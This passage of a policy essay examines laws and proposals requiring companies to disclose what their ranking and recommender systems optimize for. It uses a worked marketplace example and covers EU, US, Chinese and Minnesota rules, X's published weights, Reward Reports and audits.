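A company can violate that ban by misdescribing what its ranking system optimizes for. In 2020 the comparison website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold positions in rankings of loans and other financial products while presenting the rankings as objective. Australia has a similar law, and in 2022 a court there ordered the hotel website Trivago to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had advertised that it helped people find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave a lot of weight to what each booking site paid per click. In about two-thirds of listings, the offer it highlighted was not the cheapest.

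The marketplace would therefore take a risk if it put "Best value for you" above the belt, and much less risk if it used "Featured" or no heading. Laws against deception punish false statements about a ranking's purpose, but a company can usually comply by saying nothing about it.

### Personal data

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling". This version can't use personal data to predict what a particular user is like or wants. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, Amazon asked the EU's General Court to free it from this duty, among others, but the court dismissed the case in November 2025.

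If the shopper switched profiling off, the marketplace would have to use an average visitor's chances of buying each product instead of hers. The belt would still rank first because it would earn more, at 24 cents against 15. The setting changes the data used to rank products for her, but the marketplace can still rank for revenue.

New York's notice also concerns personal data, but it applies to prices rather than rankings. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* gives the required wording: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice must appear with the price. A company that ignores a warning from the attorney general faces a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. Insurers, many financial companies and some subscription discounts are exempt. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, the law took effect in November 2025, and customers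 may already have seen the notice in food delivery apps.

The marketplace charges everyone $40 for the belt, so it wouldn't have to show the notice. A customer who does see the notice doesn't learn whether her data raised or lowered the price, or which data mattered. New York City's council has cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged more to customers whose phone batteries were low. Such a customer would learn from the notice that the app had used her data, but not that it had charged her more because her battery was low.

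Some legislators now want to ban surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different amounts for the same product. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that the city's council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November for a bill against it that exempts genuine discounts and loyalty schemes. The state legislature passed a similar bill in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle already have bans. In October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

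### Purposes

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover search, feeds and rankings. Article 16 requires companies to publicise the "basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms" of their services (*Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022). This is the clearest requirement to disclose an objective in any of these laws. Read plainly, it would require the marketplace to tell the shopper that its feed is meant to raise revenue.

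But companies only have to publish this information "in a suitable manner", and the provisions don't specify how precise a purpose must be. A company could state its purpose as "to help customers find products they like" or "to increase sales", and a shopper wouldn't learn from either that the software multiplies her chance of buying by the commission. A company that breaks the rule may get only a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform.

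Other articles restrict the objective. Companies may not set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive consumption, or use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. They must let users turn off personal targeting or recommendations altogether. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government and submit a self-assessment. In August 2022, China's internet regulator published summaries of the first 30 registered algorithms, including some from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Douyin.

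The provisions also require companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to prominently display content that fits them, for example on front pages and in lists of popular searches. A Chinese feed therefore serves the state's goals as well as the company's, and a user who reads only the company's statement of purpose may not learn how much each affects the ranking.

### Weights and experiments

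Minnesota's social media law addresses a ranking system's objective less directly. It took effect on 1 July 2025 and requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and users' "expressed preferences", and how they weight these assessments against the other signals in their rankings. The law's text appears in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, a 2026 act that also requires platforms, from July 2027, to explain how they estimate users' ages.

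The Minnesota Legislature's *325M.31 Definitions* excludes time spent, comments and reshares from expressed preferences, because people may react to things they consider poor. Milli and colleagues found such a gap between reactions and preferences on Twitter, where the ranking selected political posts that users said they wanted less. If a feed gave replies a large weight and stated preferences almost none, its users in Minnesota should be able to find that out. They would then know that the feed was not mainly tuned to what they had asked for, even if the company never said what it was tuned to.

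Platforms also have to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and report how it affected people's viewing of content they considered low-quality or didn't want. Most A/B tests on a large platform would be big enough to count. This requirement is unusual because it covers a ranking's effects as well as its inputs. If an engineer tested a higher weight on replies, the public could learn that people then saw more posts they disliked, though the company wouldn't have to report how the test affected its revenue.

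None of this would help the woman with back pain, because the marketplace is probably exempt. The law excludes search engines, as well as shopping sites where users' own content is incidental. The table gives examples of what the marketplace might write to comply with each rule.

| Rule | What the marketplace might write | Would she learn that it ranks for revenue? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | "We consider your purchases, prices and popularity, because these help us show products that people buy" | Only if it lists commission as a factor or revenue as a reason |
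| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | "Turn off personalised recommendations" | No |
| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | A similar explanation, in its terms for sellers | Only if she read those terms and they mentioned commission |
| EU ban on undisclosed paid placement, and FTC guidance | "Sponsored", beside products whose sellers paid for their position | No |
| New York's pricing notice | Nothing, since everyone pays the same price | No |
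| China's provisions, Article 16 | "We recommend products to match your interests and increase sales" | Yes, though only in general terms |
| Minnesota's social media law | Nothing, since it is probably exempt | No |

### What companies publish

Large platforms describe their rankings in varying detail. Meta publishes "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram, which list the signals its software uses and some of the reactions it predicts, such as whether a user will comment. The cards show that predicted comments affect ranking, but not how much they count relative to likes.

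X has published much more, including the weights in its ranking formula. These almost fully specify the software's immediate objective, but they don't show why X chose them. Engineers might have kept the weights that made people stay longest or those that sold the most advertising, and readers can't tell which from the published numbers.

Users also have to find the settings these laws require and bother to use them. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 24 per cent of the American users had already left X's ranked feed for the chronological one. That share may be near the maximum for any platform, because X shows the two feeds side by side at the top of the screen. The participants were also study volunteers in a country where Article 38 doesn't apply.

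### Regulators and courts

Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps went back to the profiled feed when reopened. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to preserve the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to do so. The ruling made the setting more usable for Dutch users but gave them no new information about what either feed was for.

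The European Commission also opened an investigation of the shopping site AliExpress in 2024, partly over the transparency of its recommendations. In June 2025 it legally bound AliExpress to its promises to make them more transparent. The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data, not for how X explained its ranking.

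American companies have mostly argued that disclosure laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it. *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law* (Dabo, 2025) reports that Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the first challenge to New York's pricing notice, brought by the National Retail Federation. He found that the notice reasonably serves the state's interest in helping consumers understand prices. The retailers appealed, and in February 2026 the privacy group EPIC filed a brief supporting the law (EPIC, 2026).

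Courts have disagreed about laws that require longer explanations. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed X's challenge to that state's law on disclosing moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

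A ruling a month later could affect the pricing bans more than the notices. Devlin describes in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* how Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law that barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. She called it a "close call", but held that the recommendations are commercial speech, so a state that restricts them must show a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal. If other courts agree, a state may find it easier to make a shop explain its software's recommendations than to forbid them.

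Minnesota's law is a harder case because it requires platforms to explain how they judge and rank content. NetChoice (2025), a trade association for technology companies, sued the day before the law took effect, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and pressures them to rank posts as the state prefers. Its litigator Paul Taske told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*‘Speech-police regime’*, 2025) that the law requires companies to disclose their specific algorithms, and that this could help bad actors and competitors. NetChoice still listed the case as "Complaint Filed" in July 2026.

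That overstates the law, which requires explanations, statistics and experimental results, but not code. The point about trade secrets is stronger, because a useful explanation of how a platform weights its signals would reveal something about the weights. X has since published its weights voluntarily, so at least one large company has decided it can accept that disclosure.

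## Should a system have to say what it is optimizing?

Most existing laws let a company keep its ranking's objective secret. There is a good case for making companies state it in enough detail for outsiders to check. Auditors, regulators and journalists would gain more from this than ordinary users, who mostly won't read a disclosure and may not know how to respond if they do. Even a truthful statement of the objective leaves out the ranking's side effects, so companies should have to publish test results as well.

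### An interest someone can check

People judge a speaker partly by what the speaker stands to gain. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Joan wants to sell a Japanese print. Listeners who know this can predict where her advice will go wrong. She may overpraise her own print, but she has no reason to mislead anyone about a print in a museum.

Knowing a ranking system's objective helps people predict what it will do, much as knowing what a person wants does, even though the system doesn't want anything. Take the marketplace that ranks products by multiplying its 10 per cent commission by the chance that a visitor will buy each one. A shopper who knew this could predict that the feed favours expensive products and that, at the same price, it favours the ones she is more likely to buy. So she could set a price range first and rely on the order within it.

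Knowing that software is good at its job is no substitute for knowing what it is optimizing. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) points out that identical traffic models will produce different routes depending on whether the software minimizes travel time or fuel. A driver who knows only that the traffic predictions are accurate can't tell which kind of route she is getting.

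The company already knows what its system is optimizing. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on the same proposal, lists the data, the model and the optimization problem as the basic elements of any machine learning task. Before training can start, someone has to define what the software will optimize. A company that tunes software has therefore chosen at least one measure to raise, whereas a human adviser may be unsure of her own motives.

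A stated objective would also give people something to hold the company to, which an unexplained list does not. Trivago got into trouble in Australia for what it had advertised. If companies had to describe their objectives, they couldn't avoid that risk by saying nothing.

An auditor could test such a description. Suppose the marketplace says that it recommends products "to match your interests". The auditor cuts the commission on the $40 back belt from 10 per cent to 2 in a copy of the system, so that a sale earns 80 cents instead of $4. The woman with back pain has an 8 per cent chance of buying the belt, so its expected revenue falls from 32 cents to 6.4. The belt drops below the heat gel, whose expected revenue is 20 cents. Her interests haven't changed, so the description left out the commission, which helped determine the order.

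This is essentially Kenton and colleagues' test for a goal. If the marketplace had trained a single model to predict revenue, the auditor would have to retrain the model with the new commission before testing it. A journalist could more simply compare the company's description with its advertising, or with what it said last year.

### What companies would publish

Gilbert and colleagues propose that the people who run a learning system write a Reward Report and keep it up to date while the system is in use. The name comes from reinforcement learning, which trains software by scoring its actions with a "reward", but the proposal covers any system that a company repeatedly retrains on new data.

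The most relevant part of the report is its section on intent. There, the designers describe the system's goal in words, list the measures in its reward and explain why they chose them. They also list any measures outside the reward that they use to tune the system, and any that they only monitor. They then describe known cases in which similar systems scored well by doing the wrong thing. Another section logs every update and the reason for it, and lists the events that would prompt a new review.

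Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. With help from its designers, they drafted a report that raises questions such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public use. But designers write these reports themselves, so a reader still has to trust them or find someone who can check.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), by a working group of researchers and policy experts, proposes compulsory disclosure. Platforms would have to publish their sources of input data and the complete list of weights for the system as a whole. They would also have to publish how they measure "long-term user value", meaning how well the results match what users want on reflection, and how they evaluate the teams that design their recommender systems.

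Disclosing what a team is rewarded for could reveal more than disclosing its ranking formula. A team might publish a formula that combines likes, replies and survey answers. If its managers reward it for the time people spend on the site, it will probably keep adjusting the formula until people stay longer. Anyone who saw only the formula would not know the goal behind those changes.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) starts from what a recommender should achieve. Its 21 authors come from universities, the BBC and companies including Google, Meta and Spotify. They list values such as well-being, privacy and usefulness, and for each one they give an example of how to measure it and a design change that might promote it. They argue that designers can't aim only to avoid bad outcomes. A rule against promoting false news, for example, doesn't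 determine which true news to promote.

Values also conflict. A platform that infers from someone's behaviour that she may have a disease could help her get treatment early, but only by invading her privacy. A company that claims to value both usefulness and privacy hasn't said much until it explains which one takes priority when they conflict.

The table combines these proposals into a disclosure for the marketplace, with invented figures.

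| What the marketplace must disclose | What it might write |
|---|---|
| Goal | "To earn more commission per visit" |
| Score | "The commission on a product, multiplied by the chance that you will buy it" |
| Data | "Your searches, clicks and purchases, and each product's price and sales" |
| How managers judge the team behind the feed | "Commission per visit over three months" |
| What we monitor but leave out of the score | "Returns and customer satisfaction" |
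| Known problem | "The feed can put expensive products above ones you are more likely to buy" |
| Effect on the order | "The first ten back-pain products cost $31 on average. If we ranked only by your chance of buying, they would cost $19" |
| Latest change | "In May we stopped marking down products that customers often return. Commission rose by 2 per cent and returns by 6 per cent" |

The shopper needs only part of this. The marketplace could write above the list: "We order these products to earn more commission, which raises the average price of the first ten by $12." An auditor would need the score and the data, and a journalist would probably be most interested in what happened in May.

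### Objections to disclosure

A company could comply with a loosely written disclosure rule by saying that it ranks by "relevance". But software can't rank by relevance until someone chooses numbers to represent it, and a more specific rule can require the company to disclose those numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act is less specific, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that the first audits under it found large differences in how platforms interpreted its definitions. The institute proposes interpreting the Act's "main parameters" as the specific data and weights a platform uses to rank.

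Weights change, however, and readers can easily misunderstand the changes. According to figures from CSMaP and Antipov, the weight on a reply fell from 27 times that of a retweet to five times between 2023 and August 2026. Mick found that X then changed the weight on "not interested" four times in about three months, from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same period, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" shrank from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. A reader who saw only the change to "not interested" could wrongly conclude that X had become more responsive to complaints.

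A log of changes would help. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Elon Musk promised in January to publish new code every four weeks with notes on what had changed. Readers also need to know how common each reaction is. A report to the moderators has a weight of −234, but according to X's explanation, as described by Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Predicted reports therefore subtract, on average, less than half as much from a post's score as predicted likes add. Companies could publish that average contribution beside each weight.

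A more serious problem is that a true statement of the objective can omit what users most need to know. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, "we maximize long-term engagement" would have been accurate but wouldn't have revealed that the recommender was changing people's tastes. X's formula also wouldn't have revealed the shift in political opinions that Gauthier and colleagues measured. Future's *Forget open source algorithms* argues, for a similar reason, that publishing code doesn't work and that the focus should be on experiments.

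In an example from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by between two and four, but this didn't mean that two to four times as many people saw them. The effect depended on how users reacted and what the software learned from those reactions. Only Twitter could know the effect, and only if it had run a test.

Disclosing the objective can still be useful, even though this objection shows that it isn't enough. Researchers can't test for every possible side effect, and knowing the objective can help them choose which ones to test for. If a feed maximises return visits, they might test whether it leads users to form habits they regret.

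Disclosure could also help people exploit the ranking. On the day X released its weights, Malk claimed in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that sharing a link was worth 40 likes and that one report could destroy a post. In the second claim, Malk mistook predicted reports for actual ones. According to Antipov, X also says that it counts a negative reaction in ranking only when the person saw the post in their home feed. A group that opens a post through a link and reports it should therefore have little effect on its ranking.

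The Knight First Amendment Institute doesn't consider the risk of gaming a good argument against transparency, since companies can detect gaming and make their rankings harder to exploit. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, 2023) treats gaming as part of the design problem, and says designers should consider how well a reaction shows that people value a post, how accurately software can predict it and how easily writers can provoke it. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because spammers could use the details of a spam filter to avoid it. They would learn much less from the feed's overall goal.

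Companies also object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. But the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that data matters much more than code. Models trained on the same data with different algorithms behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm. A rival with X's weights but not its users' data couldn't reproduce its feed, so the weights are less valuable than they may seem. A marketplace that negotiates a different commission with each seller has a better claim to secrecy. It could give those figures to an auditor in confidence and publish only its goal and how the commissions affect the ranking.

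Finally, users may ignore a disclosure or trust it too much. *User Insights into Recommendation Algorithm Reporting* (2022), by the digital rights organisation CDT, found that users know little about how recommendations work. CDT tested four kinds of report with them, including one on what a platform had inferred about the user. Better reports might attract more readers, but disclosure can work even if very few people read it, since one journalist can warn thousands of shoppers.

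Excessive trust is harder to prevent. In Veltri and colleagues' experiment, describing a list as ordered by popularity made people more willing to choose from it. Publishing code can also reassure people more than it should. After X released its code, readers commenting on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders couldn't confirm that X ran the published version. Musk had promised in July to invite independent reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

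### Protecting people who never read the notice

Other measures don't rely on users becoming suspicious. One is to balance the order, as Epstein and colleagues did by alternating pages that favoured one candidate with pages that favoured the other. With six parties, someone has to decide which ones get equal space. Balancing also works badly when the evidence favours one side. If nine good studies find that a remedy is useless and one finds that it works, a page that alternates between the two views misrepresents the evidence.

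Another option is to let people choose their ranking. Stray and Renée DiResta have built MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that more than 60,000 people use every day. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows its settings. Users can see and change what share of posts comes from accounts they follow, from posts those accounts liked and from posts popular across the network. They can then set how much the ranking favours posts that are engaging or constructive. Users can therefore see the objective and, if they dislike it, change it instead of trying to correct for it in their heads.

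Stray and colleagues cite research showing that user controls that do nothing can still make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice even large effects from controls that work. Many people will also keep the default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wants the default feed to serve long-term user value. It opposes making a chronological feed the standard alternative, because such a feed rewards constant posting.

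Outside audits can reveal effects that neither the company nor its users expected. The institute proposes that platforms continuously run "holdout" experiments lasting at least a year, in which a group of users keeps the old design while everyone else receives the changes. The platform would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them. If a year of changes left people less satisfied than the holdout group, the public would find out, which would give the company a reason to avoid such changes.

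Even a good audit can detect only the effects it measures. A satisfaction survey, for example, wouldn't reveal a change in political opinions. A holdout, like the field experiments on feeds, would also miss any effect on what writers post.

Lawmakers could go further and impose a duty of loyalty. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to users somewhat like those of doctors and lawyers. Under a strict version, the marketplace couldn't put the belt above the gel just because the belt made it more money. Lina Khan and David Pozen questioned in 2019 whether a company that makes money from users' attention can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

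It can also be unclear what loyalty requires. Stray and colleagues describe a user who asks for dieting videos when the platform has reason to think she has an eating disorder. Respecting her choice might harm her, but overriding it would mean using an inference about her health against her stated wishes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes the narrower standard that AI systems that select or produce information should be aligned with people's epistemic goals, such as gaining knowledge and avoiding error. That standard would be easier to apply to a search engine than to a shop or an entertainment feed.

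Legislators could instead prohibit certain objectives, such as ranking children's feeds by time spent. This would protect children whose parents had never heard of ranking systems, but the company might switch to a closely related measure, such as the number of visits. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes a firmer rule, under which platforms would have to optimise children's feeds for long-term value and turn personalisation off if they didn't know enough about what that value was.

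Most of these measures still depend on someone knowing the objective. A court can't easily decide whether the marketplace was loyal, and a regulator can't confirm that a feed is no longer optimized for time spent, unless they can see what the software is set to increase and what its designers are aiming for. Disclosure to auditors and regulators would therefore be worthwhile even if shoppers never read it.

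### Would a name or a voice make people more careful?

If people are vigilant mainly toward those who communicate with them, designers could give a ranking visible signs of agency. A marketplace, for example, might have a character called Robin present its list aloud. Shoppers would then at least notice that the order of the products had been chosen.

There is little evidence that this would make her more careful. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a conversational format alone didn't make people more likely to notice that some books were being promoted.

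The company would choose the character, which makes misplaced trust more likely, because people judge faces quickly and the company can pick one that makes a good impression. The shopper might ask whether Robin seems kind, when she should be asking what the marketplace earns. A character could also bring back the social pressure that Sah and colleagues found with human advisers, since turning down Robin's suggestion might feel rude.

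It would probably be better to name the real agent and its stake, with a line such as "We earn $4 if you buy this belt and $1 if you buy the gel". This doesn't imply that the software has a mind. It also fits the experiments on defaults, in which people could resist a pre-selected option when they thought about what the company wanted.

The choice is becoming more pressing because, as Marchal and colleagues observe, people often use language models in place of traditional search. Companies will therefore present many rankings in a conversational voice for commercial reasons, whether or not that makes users more careful.

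Researchers could test the effect by showing shoppers two kinds of list, one ordered to suit them and one ordered to earn commission. Each shopper would see Robin, the line about earnings, both, or neither. If Robin made people choose the first product more often from both lists, the character would have created misplaced trust. If people chose it less often from both, they would be avoiding good recommendations along with bad ones. If their caution were useful, they would choose it less often only from the list ordered to earn commission.
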